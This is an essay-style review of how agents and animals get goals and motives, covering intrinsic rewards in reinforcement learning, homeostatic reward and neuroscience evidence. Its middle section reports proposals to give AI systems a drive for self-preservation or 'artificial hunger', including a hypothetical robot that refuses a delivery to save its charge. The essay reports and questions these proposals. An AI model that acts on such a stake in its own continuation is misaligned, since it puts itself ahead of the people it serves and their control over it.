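A reinforcement learner normally starts with a fixed description of its situation, a fixed list of actions and a fixed reward. Molinaro and Collins argue that in people, all three depend on the current goal. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing a slalom. The racer attends to the gates and considers only routes that pass them on the correct side. The other skier can ignore the gates and take any route to the friends. Reaching the finish quickly rewards only the racer.

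Evidence suggests that goals affect how the brain represents objects and actions, and what counts as a reward. In one brain-imaging study, people imagined using various objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several areas of the cortex reflected how useful an object was for the current purpose, not just what it was. In another study, part of the parietal cortex responded differently to the same grasping movement depending on whether the aim was to eat the object or put it somewhere. Runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they had hoped to run. People can also treat a new, otherwise neutral event as a reward, and learn from it, as soon as it serves their goal.

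Molinaro and Collins therefore define reward as a signal that measures performance with respect to the current goal. This reverses the order in the reward hypothesis, where the reward comes first and the goal is whatever collects the most of it. An agent in the corridor could apply their definition by storing a goal g and giving itself a reward of 1 when its cell matches g and 0 otherwise. Changing g from 5 to 1 would then change the reward without anyone outside the agent having to move anything, but something must now set g.

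Molinaro and Collins propose that people choose goals much as they choose actions, by comparing values. Expected benefits, other people's example, progress and undirected exploration can all contribute to the choice. Someone might decide to become a doctor because they expect a good salary, because a parent is one, because they find they are learning a lot about the human body, or for no particular reason. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that nobody yet has a precise account of how these influences combine.

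Their theory is circular, as they acknowledge, because goals determine what feels rewarding and past rewards determine which goals seem valuable. They think the circle is probably real and could explain how interests develop, since somebody who enjoys one chess problem has more reason to choose another. It could also explain part of addiction, if a drug inflates the reward for seeking it. However, the circle can't start by itself, because something must have value before there is a first goal. They trace the value of some goals to the body's innate set points.

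If choosing a goal is an ordinary decision by value, it is less clearly a separate half of agency. LeCun's configurator already chooses subgoals to minimize a fixed cost function, and one could describe a career in medicine as a very large subgoal. The grid experiment suggests one difference, which is that people stick to a chosen goal more than its value alone explains. But an engineer could add this kind of commitment to a planner without giving it any new source of value.

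### Agents that set their own goals

Roboticists call an agent *autotelic* if it proposes its own goals and finds it rewarding to approach them. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others have developed such agents. A typical one repeats a cycle:

1. It generates possible goals, for example by taking situations from its memory or imagining them with its world model.
2. It picks one according to some score, such as how much it has recently improved at similar goals.
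3. It tries to reach the goal, using a policy that takes goals as input.
4. It compares the result with the goal and gives itself a reward.
5. It updates its policy, its world model and its record of progress.

An agent can be curious without choosing its own goals. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) distinguishes three uses of intrinsic motivation. Designers can add an intrinsic reward to the task reward so that the agent explores more while it works. They can also use intrinsic motivation to train a separate exploration policy that gathers data, or to choose goals for the agent to practise. Seven of the 18 methods in the review set goals. The other 11 reward certain kinds of experience, and the agent need not represent any outcome it is aiming for.

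### Three families of intrinsic reward

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, sort these rewards into three families. Each family contains many variants, but one formula for each shows the difference:

| Family | One formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | r = \|ŝ′ − s′\| | The next state s′ differs from the predicted state ŝ′ |
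| Entropy | r = −log₂(N(s) / N) | The agent has spent few of its N visits in state s |
| Competency | r = max I(S′; A \| s) | The agent's action A has a large influence on the next state S′ |

The curiosity formula measures only the size of a prediction error. Other formulas of this kind reward a decrease in that error, or disagreement among several predictors trained on the same experience.

Suppose the corridor agent has made 32 visits to cells, 16 of them to cell 3 and one to cell 2. Under an entropy reward, another visit to cell 3 earns −log₂(16/32) = 1 bit, and another visit to cell 2 earns −log₂(1/32) = 5 bits. The agent will go to cell 2 even if it can already predict perfectly what is there. Counting visits works in a corridor, but a robot with a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so most methods in this family measure how far a new state is from the most similar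 states in memory.

The competency formula is called *empowerment*. I(S′; A | s) is the mutual information between action and result, or how much an observer who sees the result can tell about the action. The formula takes the maximum over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its available actions. In cell 3, a step left and a step right lead to different cells, so an observer can tell the action from the result, and the empowerment is 1 bit. If cell 3 were icy and the agent slid left or right at random whichever way it stepped, the empowerment would be 0. A junction with four reliable exits has an empowerment of 2 bits.

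Other competency methods teach *skills*. The agent receives a random skill number z and acts, and a classifier then predicts z from the states the agent visited. The reward is log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z), where q is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct number and p is the chance of drawing it. With four equally likely skills, the agent receives 2 bits when the classifier gives the correct number a probability of 1, and nothing when it gives all four numbers equal probability. The agent therefore learns four behaviours with recognisably different results, though none need be useful.

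### The noisy television

A reward for prediction error has a well-known defect. In *World Discovery Models* (2019), Azar, Piot and colleagues describe an agent in front of a television that shows only static. The agent can never predict the next frame, so it receives a high reward for as long as it stays there. Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*.

Suppose an agent can watch static, work on a puzzle or repeat a task it has mastered. We measure its prediction error before and after an hour of each activity.

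| Activity | Error before | Error after | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mastered task | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

After the hour, the static and the puzzle both have an error of 0.5, so a reward for prediction error is the same for both. If further practice reduces the error on the puzzle to 0.4, the agent will prefer the static. A reward for *learning progress*, the fall in error, is 0.3 for the puzzle and zero for the other two. This reward also disappears once the agent has learned all it can from the puzzle, so the agent can look for something else. People seem to use a similar signal. In the studies Molinaro and Collins review, people choosing among learning tasks considered both their progress and their performance, and moved to harder tasks as they improved on easier ones.

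Learning progress is harder to measure than to define. An agent has to compare its present model with an earlier one, and chance variation can look like improvement. If it samples the static briefly and happens to measure an error of 0.52 and then 0.47, it will credit itself with progress of 0.05. Azar and colleagues consider such rewards fundamentally harder to train with than prediction error. They propose comparing two predictions of the same future observation, one made without the agent's latest observation and the other made with it:

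r = L(without latest observation) − L(with latest observation),

where L, the loss, is the surprise of that observation under each prediction. Suppose an agent thinks there is one chance in four that a red ball lies behind a door, and a glance through the keyhole makes it certain. When it later finds the ball, the two losses are 2 bits and 0, so the glance earns 2 bits. A frame of static doesn't help to predict a later frame, so both losses are large, but they cancel out. In two-dimensional navigation tasks, an agent with this reward explored successfully while agents with other rewards followed the noise.

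*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still described reliable exploration around such distractions as an open problem, and proposed another reward based on learning progress. One difficulty is that an agent can pursue noise in practice even when its reward should in theory lead it to ignore noise. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested this in a small grid with ordinary floor, slippery ice and lava that ended the run. One agent received a reward for *information gain*, the expected change in its model's predictions after seeing the result of an action. It should have lost interest in the ice once it had learned how unpredictable the ice was. It explored the grid more thoroughly than any other agent, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava.

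An agent that maximised empowerment had the opposite problem. It never died, but it stayed where it started. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it recognised that it had no control there. The benefit was smaller for an agent that had to learn its own description of the grid from images. In that setting, an agent rewarded for novelty could unexpectedly earn reward from familiar places, because its learned description of them kept changing slightly and they counted as new. It therefore had little need to go anywhere else.

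### New concepts before new goals

An agent's goals, like its motives in the last result, depend on how it describes the world. Byrnes argues that people can like only concepts in their learned model, such as football. A person might find some pattern rewarding if they came across it, but they can't want it or plan to bring it about until their model contains it.

A reader objected that a person who loves two species of cat must in some sense already like a third, similar species they have never met. Byrnes replied that the person would like the third species if they thought of it, but until then they neither like nor dislike it. He compared this to asking a woman whether she already found her boyfriend cute a year before she knew he existed. They disagree partly about the word "like". The claim about planning is more substantial, because a planner has to represent the outcome it is searching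 for.

Suppose the light in cell 2 flickers, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it enters the cell while the light is on. If the agent represents its situation only by cell number, it can't distinguish lit visits from dark ones. If the light is on half the time, the agent can learn that entering cell 2 earns a reward of ½ on average. But it can't wait in cell 3 for the light, because it can't represent "cell 2 while lit" as a goal. Once representation learning separates the lit cell from the dark one, the agent can adopt that goal. In this sense, the agent has to form a new pattern before it can adopt a new goal.

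Exploration helps by changing the data from which the agent learns its concepts. A robot in a kitchen where nobody has ever opened a drawer can model the drawers as lines on the front of a cabinet and still predict everything it sees. If curiosity leads the robot to pull a handle, the front moves, spoons appear, and the model makes a large error. To predict what happens next time, the model needs features that distinguish a drawer from a painted panel and an open drawer from a shut one. The robot can then choose "drawer open" as a goal, and practising it will probably uncover more to learn. In Sutton's Oak design, new features likewise come before new subtasks.

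Some experimental evidence suggests that curious behaviour improves what a system can recognise. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Santana, Costa and Colombini, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment by Nick Haber and colleagues in which an agent had two networks. One predicted the consequences of the agent's actions, and the other predicted where the first would make mistakes. The agent chose actions that it expected to cause such mistakes. It learned in stages to move around, attend to objects and interact with them. It also learned better visual features for detecting, locating and recognising objects than competing methods did.

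An agent can also form new goals without a discovery of this kind. A child can use concepts from stories to form the goal of fighting a dragon, and people often reuse and recombine earlier goals. They also adopt each other's goals, which Molinaro and Collins call "goal contagion". Byrnes's point still holds in these cases, since the child needs the concepts that make up the dragon. But an agent can get goals from conversation and imagination that it would never have reached through its own exploration. Goals can also lead to concepts, since an agent that attempts something far-fetched explores its surroundings in a more structured way than one that wanders about.

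### Twenty-four motives compared

Keller and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far of how well intrinsic rewards help an agent build a world model. They tested 24 rewards, nine from the curiosity family, four from entropy and 11 from competency. Earlier comparisons covered fewer rewards and used different learning algorithms, so it was hard to tell what caused differences in their results. Keller's team used the same framework for every agent. It was based on DreamerV3, a program that learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences imagined with that model.

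They combined each reward with up to three ways of learning representations. The first trained the model to reconstruct the current observation from its internal state. The second trained it to predict an encoded version of the next observation, and the third trained it to match its internal state to an encoded version of the current observation. The second and third also discouraged redundant features.

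The intrinsic reward trained only the exploration policy, so it could affect the world model only through the experience that policy collected. A separate predictor learned to predict the task rewards the agent came across, but those rewards did not influence the exploration or the model. After the exploration, the researchers trained a new policy inside the model to collect the predicted task rewards. They tested this policy before it had practised the task outside the model, which they call *zero-shot* control. They then let it practise and measured how quickly it adapted.

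The tasks included controlling a robot arm in a simulated kitchen and 25 problems of moving simulated bodies, with a million steps of exploration for the movement problems. The hardest general test was Craftax Classic, an open-ended game in which the agent sees only images and has to gather resources and make tools. Some achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, depend on a series of earlier ones. Agents explored this game for five million steps.

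On the movement tasks, where the agents had direct readings from their joints, many intrinsic rewards produced zero-shot policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task. In Craftax, the best policy reached 51 per cent of the task-trained score. Simple curiosity did particularly well there, so that policy's reward was plain prediction error or something close to it. Many entropy and competency rewards did no better than random exploration. Overall, the strongest combination of reward family and method was curiosity with reconstruction, though no single reward was best everywhere.

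With practice, the best agent in Craftax was one trained with a novelty reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies how different a state is from others in the same episode by how unfamiliar it is over the agent's whole life. After 500,000 steps of practice, this agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The second agent needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. These figures leave out the first agent's five million steps of exploration, so for a single task, training on it from the beginning would have taken fewer steps in total. Exploration is worthwhile if several tasks can share the same model.

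More complicated rewards were not reliably better. The next table shows the average gain over learning from scratch across nine combinations of task and representation method, as a percentage of the task-trained score.

| Simpler reward | Gain | More elaborate relative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7% | Prediction error in features learned specially for the reward | 12.8% |
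| Disagreement among several predictors | 19.8% | Disagreement, adjusted for earlier steps in the imagined sequence | 10.7% |
| Lifelong novelty | 20.1% | Lifelong novelty multiplied by novelty within the episode (Never Give Up) | 23.8% |
| Distance from similar past states | −1.7% | The same idea, with a learned set of typical states | 25.8% |

The comparison is less fair to the competency family than to the others. Many of its methods teach an agent skills, but the researchers wanted to measure only the value of the experience, so the new policies could not use those skills. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how useful the skills would be to an agent that kept them. The researchers acknowledge that planning with the skills might help in long tasks. They also suspect that these methods struggle with images because it is hard to estimate mutual information from them.

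The most surprising result is that more training in imagination can make a policy worse at adapting later. The researchers gave each new policy 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates inside the fixed world model before it began to practise. In a walking task with images, more updates improved both the policy's first attempts and its later adaptation. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the first attempts but made later adaptation worse. At 500,000 updates, the first attempts no longer improved, and adaptation was much worse.

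Keller and colleagues suggest that the model was accurate about familiar situations but poor at the ones the agent needed to reach next. Long training in such a model makes a policy very good at what the model already covers and more likely to keep doing it. For example, a player who has rehearsed gathering wood thousands of times in a model with hardly any stone will be slow to try mining. This bears on the argument about new concepts, because more planning with the concepts an agent already has can't replace experience that would give it new ones.

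The study supports intrinsic motivation more than the claim that agents must choose their own goals. The kind of curious agent that did best in Craftax follows a reward for surprise and doesn't need to represent an outcome and commit to it. Its experience helped when somebody later gave it a task, which is useful in an agent that takes goals from others. The result is therefore compatible with either view of who should choose an agent's goals.

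### Who chose the rule

Even when an agent chooses its own goals by learning progress, a designer has chosen learning progress as the criterion. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes this point about the whole field, including curious agents, autotelic agents and systems such as POET and XLand, which widen the range of problems a learner meets. In all of them, an engineered signal or generator defines what counts as development, whether through prediction error, novelty or something else.

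Some researchers have tried to avoid writing such a rule by asking a language model for interesting problems, on the grounds that it has learned what people find interesting. According to *Is this machine playing?*, these systems usually still filter the suggestions with an explicit measure of interest, a reward or a program that checks solutions. The problems a model picks may also differ from the ones people would pick. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports such a difference and raises the concern that models used in automated research could steer science towards aims that people don't share.

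*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes 18 runs, across six language models, in which the agent had no task and ran in a loop with a lasting memory. The agents settled into one of three patterns: some carried out projects over many cycles, some investigated their own thought processes, and others theorised about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run. This looks like a preference, but we would also expect it from a predictor continuing a text about an AI with nothing to do. And because the loop kept prompting the models, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have started anything themselves.

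The objection about the designer would apply to people as well. O'Reilly and colleagues hold that even the most abstract human goals, such as finishing a paper, must ultimately rest on reinforcers that evolution built in, including social approval, a sense of order and the pleasure of understanding something new. If an agent's goals are its own only when nothing outside it supplied the standard for choosing them, nobody has goals of their own. An agent could choose its standard too, but it would need another standard to make that choice, and so on without end.

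It makes more sense to ask how far the standard fixes the agent's goals in advance. A reward for reaching cell 5 fixes the goal completely. A reward for learning progress doesn't specify any cell, puzzle or drawer, so the agent's goals depend on what it has already learned and what it happens to meet. Two agents with the same rule could become expert at quite different things, possibly things their designer had never heard of. The rule still affects what an agent does, as motivation did in the corridor. When the information-seeking agent and the empowerment agent were placed in the same grid, one slid across the ice while the other stayed at home.

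## The view that motivation comes from bodily need, and what brains show

An agent rewarded for learning progress can become expert at puzzles or at drawers, but a person still had to choose learning progress as the reward. Some biologists and neuroscientists think that for living things, nobody has to make this choice. An animal's body stops working unless it eats, drinks and keeps warm, so some outcomes are bad for the animal whether or not anyone defines them as bad. On this view, motivation starts with such needs, and no outcome can matter to a system that lacks them.

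### Something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) object that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of preserving itself. Organisms pursue this goal through *homeostasis*, keeping the body's condition within the limits needed for survival. In animals with minds, Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well homeostasis is working.

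Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* sums up Man and Damasio's proposal as a robot that can sense threats to its own existence. For example, a gripper with a soft skin that registers cuts could have a reason to let go of broken glass even without instructions about glass. Man and Damasio predict that such machines would work better across a range of environments. They say more cautiously that the machines might acquire motivation under certain conditions.

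*AGI Needs Hunger*, a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is less cautious. It calls current AI systems "fundamentally unmotivated" because their objectives come from outside and they have no internal pressure to persist. According to the paper, they lack metabolic scarcity. An animal constantly uses up energy, so it must keep acting to get more. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence will need a similar "artificial hunger" to have real agency, direct its own learning and be conscious.

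Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, also traces an agent's drives to self-preservation, which he says gives rise to risk avoidance and, in people, to ambition and the desire for approval. But he defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. This makes self-interest a requirement by definition, so a system that could do any job for its users but wanted nothing for itself would not count as generally intelligent, however capable it was.

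Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, extend the argument to concern for others in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They want agents for eldercare and disaster response to have an intrinsic motivation to preserve other people's well-being, which they say current systems lack. But an agent with needs of its own also has a reason to put them first, so having needs does not easily lead to kindness.

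Self-preservation also explains some animal motives poorly. A rat can live without mating, and a parent that defends its young risks the body that homeostasis is supposed to protect. Evolution favoured these motives because animals that had them left more descendants. The view can account for such cases if "need" covers everything evolution made animals want, but then it is no longer the claim that motivation comes from having something to lose.

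### Jaeger's stronger claim

Man and Damasio think a machine could have the right kind of need. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that nothing running on an ordinary digital computer could, even if the computer is inside a robot. His argument starts with a single cell, whose metabolism produces proteins and lipids. The proteins fold into working shapes, and the lipids assemble into membranes, only because the cell tightly regulates its internal chemistry. That regulation depends on transport across the membrane, which requires both the membrane and working proteins. Each process maintains the conditions for the others, so the cell manufactures itself, which biologists call *autopoiesis*.

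According to Jaeger, a cell's primary goal is to keep itself going, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium that swims towards food is an agent in this sense, although it has no thoughts or intentions. A program gets its instructions, data and objective from people, so he considers it their tool, even if it selects many of its own tasks. He points out that engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because the enzymes that read its genes are products of those genes. He concludes that "AI agent" is a misnomer and predicts that artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, will come out of a biological laboratory.

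Jaeger accepts that a program can emulate self-producing processes, and notes that people have long known how to do this with simple grids of cells on a computer. He doubts that such an emulation would be complete or would amount to the real thing. Whether a simulated agent is a real one depends on what agency is. If an agent is a system that physically rebuilds itself, simulating one doesn't create an agent, just as simulating a storm doesn't create rain. But if an agent is a system that selects actions for their outcomes, as in the corridor, the simulation is an agent too, just as a simulated calculator really adds.

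Living material alone doesn't seem to be enough for agency either. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, discusses robots controlled by living neurons. These robots showed no evidence of agency. The paper argues that this is because neurons cut off from an animal's metabolism, hormones and body merely process signals. Yet neurons in a culture still metabolise and can die. I think it matters more that the neurons' survival didn't depend on where the robot drove. An engineer could build that kind of dependence into a machine with no living cells.

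### Reward as a return to balance

To turn a need into something an agent can learn from, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start with a *set point*, the ideal level of some bodily quantity such as glucose. In the simplest version of their theory, the *drive* is the distance between the present level h and the set point h*, and the reward is the fall in that distance:

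D(h) = |h* − h|,

r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal adds 20 units.

| Level before eating | Level after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 95 | 115 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

If the meal is in cell 5 of the corridor, an agent at level 60 has a reason to walk there and an agent at level 95 has a reason to stay away, even though the map and the food are the same for both. In the earlier examples, a designer had to move the reward to change the agent's choice, but here the agent's own condition changes it.

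The simple version makes a meal worth 20 at every level up to 80, although food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. The full theory raises each distance to a power n, sums the results across all the body's needs and takes the m-th root. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of its distance. The same meal is then worth 40² − 20² = 1,200 at level 60, and 20² − 0² = 400 at level 80.

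In this version, one need also reduces the value of meeting another. Suppose an animal at level 80 for food is also 40 units short of water. Its drive is √(20⁴ + 40⁴), or about 1,649, before the meal and √(40⁴) = 1,600 afterwards. The meal now reduces the drive by only 49, so the animal should look for water.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its deviations from the set point over time, provided that it discounts later rewards. Suppose an animal is at level 60 and its set point is 100. It can eat until it reaches 100, for a reward of 40, or first let its level fall to 10 and then recover to 100. Without discounting, the second option also gives a total reward of 40 (−50 + 90), although it might kill the animal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total falls to 31 (−50 + 81), so the animal eats at once.

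The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, just after a cue. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent that could respond to the cue or do nothing learned the same response from homeostatic reward.

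All this gives the reward a source inside the agent, but it does not explain the set point used as the standard, which in animals comes from evolution. Keramati and Gutkin also note that the drive can be read as the surprise of finding an organism in a given state, as in active inference. People who disagree about whether a body is essential can therefore use the same mathematics.

### Needs in software

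Critics of the bodily-need view can point out that h could equally be a number in a computer. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* trains artificial agents on rewards of this kind. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* (2026) reports on a more general framework for agents that regulate an internal environment, which includes a three-dimensional virtual world where they have to survive. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* leaves out the body and proposes that a conversational agent should regulate things such as its competence and its affiliation with the user.

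Someone who thinks only real needs count will reply that nothing goes wrong in these programs when the number falls. A simulated animal "dies" at zero because a programmer chose to end the run there. The conversational agent would keep running if its need for affiliation went unmet for a year. This reply is weaker against a robot, whose battery can run flat and whose joints can seize up.

A different reply is that an assigned objective already produces most of the useful behaviour. A delivery robot that plans well will recharge itself, because a flat battery would prevent the next delivery. Recharging is a subgoal, much like reaching cell 4 in the corridor. We could distinguish this robot from one with a bodily need for charge by giving each a final parcel whose delivery would use all its remaining charge. The first robot will deliver the parcel, while the second may refuse. The two robots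 differ in motivation, but most buyers would prefer the one that makes the delivery.

Man and Damasio's prediction about a range of environments suggests a fairer test of ability. Engineers could build two identical robots with the same internal sensors, reward one for keeping its body in working order and give the other an ordinary task, then move both to an unfamiliar place. If the robot with the ordinary task coped just as well, the bodily need would have added nothing to the other robot's competence. *AGI Needs Hunger* also claims to make falsifiable predictions, so by its own standard this sort of evidence matters.

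Li's preprint *Metabolic Self-Organization*, which has not been peer reviewed, gives a small language model a finite energy budget that shrinks as it produces text, on the hypothesis that vulnerability can bring about agency. A change in the model's behaviour would not be enough to show this. The experimenter would also need a control model that had the same budget and the same information about it but lost nothing when the budget ran out.

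No result of this kind would change Jaeger's mind about agency, because he would ask how the robot is organised and whether it makes its own parts. Evidence could more easily count against his forecast about general intelligence. If programs with assigned objectives came to do whatever people can do, he could still deny that they were agents, but we could no longer infer much about their abilities from that.

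### Mice that stop eating

Mice bred by Richard Palmiter's group show that an animal in great bodily need can fail to act, which would not be expected if motivation came from that need. The mice lack an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine, a chemical messenger. *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice* (Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues, 1999) reports that they are born normal but gradually move and eat less, and die at three weeks. *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (Palmiter, 2008) reports that a daily dose of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, restores activity and feeding for about ten hours.

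The mice seem to have most of what they need for eating even without the drug. *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, an early paper on them, found that within minutes of an injection they ate more than ordinary mice. The circuits for feeding must therefore have developed without dopamine. According to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*, the mice still prefer sugar to water, so they can tell the two apart and like sugar better.

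The bodies of dopamine-deficient mice also register the need. *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* describes experiments in which mice received either insulin, which lowers blood sugar, or a compound that stops cells from using sugar. The dopamine-deficient mice adjusted their blood sugar much as normal mice do, but only the normal mice ate in response. When the researchers used a virus to restore dopamine production in the central part of the caudate putamen, a region deep in the brain, the dopamine-deficient mice fed themselves and survived, but a sudden lack of usable sugar still didn't make them eat.

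In another study, Palmiter's group restored dopamine to the dorsal striatum, which overlaps with that region. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* reports that the mice then learned to press a lever for food and pressed as often as normal mice when the food required more presses. The paper attributes the original deficit to a loss of motivation.

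However, dopamine also affects movement, and a mouse that can hardly move will eat little even if it is motivated to eat. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* recorded dopamine-deficient mice for six hours at night, up to 72 hours after their last dose. They began as many bouts of feeding as normal mice and spent as long on them, but ate much less. They also had trouble with hard pellets, so the experimenters gave them a gel. The paper concludes that they had not lost the motivation to eat.

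It would therefore be too simple to say that these mice perceive but have no motivation. They do show, however, that a bodily need is not itself a motive. A starving animal's body can respond to the shortage of food, yet the animal may not do enough to save itself unless other circuits turn the need into action.

### People who wait for a prompt

Some people show a similar gap without such severe difficulty in moving. Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in both halves of the brain, can leave a patient sitting for hours with nothing in mind. In *Auto-Activation Deficit*, Laplane and Dubois (2001) describe how such patients can still answer questions and carry out tasks when prompted. They keep most of their knowledge and skills but rarely use them on their own.

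Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting Force from Money*, compared 13 patients with the activation deficit to 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were off medication. In one task, the experimenter told participants how hard to squeeze a handle. In the other, the sum of money on offer varied, and a harder squeeze won a larger share of it. The patients followed the instructions as well as the comparison group did. Their skin response also varied with the stakes, which suggests that the money affected them emotionally. But unlike the comparison group, they did not squeeze harder for larger sums.

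These patients understood the task, could produce the force and reacted to the reward, so at least these three abilities can be separate from self-started action. This supports a division into separate parts, although not quite the two that Hawkins's map suggests, because some part of the brain valued the outcome but that valuation failed to drive behaviour.

### Animals without a cortex

The opposite experiment removes most of the learned model and leaves the older structures. *Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews studies in which surgeons removed the cortex of rats, in some cases soon after birth. The rats eat, groom, swim, play and defend themselves. Males and females can mate with normal partners, though some of their mating movements are abnormal, and females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise young. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy find their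 way around by sight and touch, and can learn to choose between two visual patterns in a maze.

Hunger, sex and parental care can evidently work without the cortex, as we would expect from Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems. But animals without a cortex also perceive and learn. A cat in this condition that uses vision to reach its food has circuits below the cortex for seeing as well as wanting. Removing the cortex therefore shows that basic motivation doesn't depend on the brain's most detailed model of the world, but it doesn't isolate a motivational part that lacks perception.

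### Damasio's patients and the card game

Damasio's own evidence that the body guides choice comes mostly from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. One of them, known as EVR, did well on intelligence tests after an operation for a brain tumour but made ruinous decisions about work and money. Damasio proposed that when an option resembles a past success or failure, people normally have a bodily reaction that helps them choose. He called these reactions *somatic markers* and thought the patients had lost the use of them.

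*Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a gambling task to measure the problem. A player draws 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but losses total $1,250 over every ten cards, so the player ends up $250 down. In the other two, every card pays $50 and losses total $250 over every ten cards, which leaves the player $250 up. Healthy people gradually moved to the decks with smaller payments, but the patients with prefrontal damage kept returning to the decks that lost money.

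*Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997) compared ten healthy players with six patients. Before the healthy players could explain why, they began to sweat slightly when about to choose from a bad deck, and they began to avoid those decks. The patients did not sweat in anticipation. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, so they seemed to have the knowledge without the corresponding motivation.

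Later studies gave simpler explanations. In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions during the game. Players who chose well usually knew enough to justify their choices, so an unconscious bodily signal wasn't needed to explain them.

In the original game, the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-Making*, rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with the same kind of damage did as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty therefore seems to lie in revising a value they have already learned. This would still hurt them in everyday life, but it could arise without a missing signal from the body.

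The gambling task is therefore weak evidence that choice depends on bodily feeling. It does suggest that learning about the world and learning what to want are hard to separate in this brain region, since a player who fails to revise a deck's value will also keep gathering the wrong experience.

### A disgusting cue that becomes attractive

The clearest experiment on how a need acts on existing knowledge comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). Robinson and Berridge trained 12 rats with three metal levers, each of which came out of the wall with its own sound. One lever was followed by sugar solution, delivered into the rat's mouth through a tube, and another by a solution about three times as salty as seawater, which the rats found disgusting. The third lever predicted nothing. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats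 learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

The experimenters then injected the rats with a hormone and a drug that together produce the signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats hurried over, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pushed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

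When the rats later tasted the salt in this state, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues as they did for sugar. But they had approached the lever before they could learn that the taste had become pleasant. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the lever lost much of its attraction, again before they had retasted the strong solution.

A learner that stores only a value for each cue could not have started to value the salt lever before tasting salt again. The temporal-difference error corrects a value only after an outcome, and every outcome of the salt lever had been bad. Homeostatic reward alone doesn't solve the problem, because although it correctly makes salt rewarding to a rat that lacks it, the stored dislike of the lever would persist until the rat next tasted salt. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant a salty taste and re-evaluated that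 taste when they needed salt.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes the change with a factor κ that depends on the state of the body. If later rewards are left out, the attraction of a cue in Robinson and Berridge's version equals its learned value plus log κ. In the usual state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a lever with a learned value of −3 stays at −3. If the deficiency raises log κ to 5, the lever's value becomes +2. The factor can't apply to every cue, because the lever that predicted nothing would then have become attractive too. It has to apply only to the cues that lead to salt, and the brain can identify those only by using what the rat has learned.

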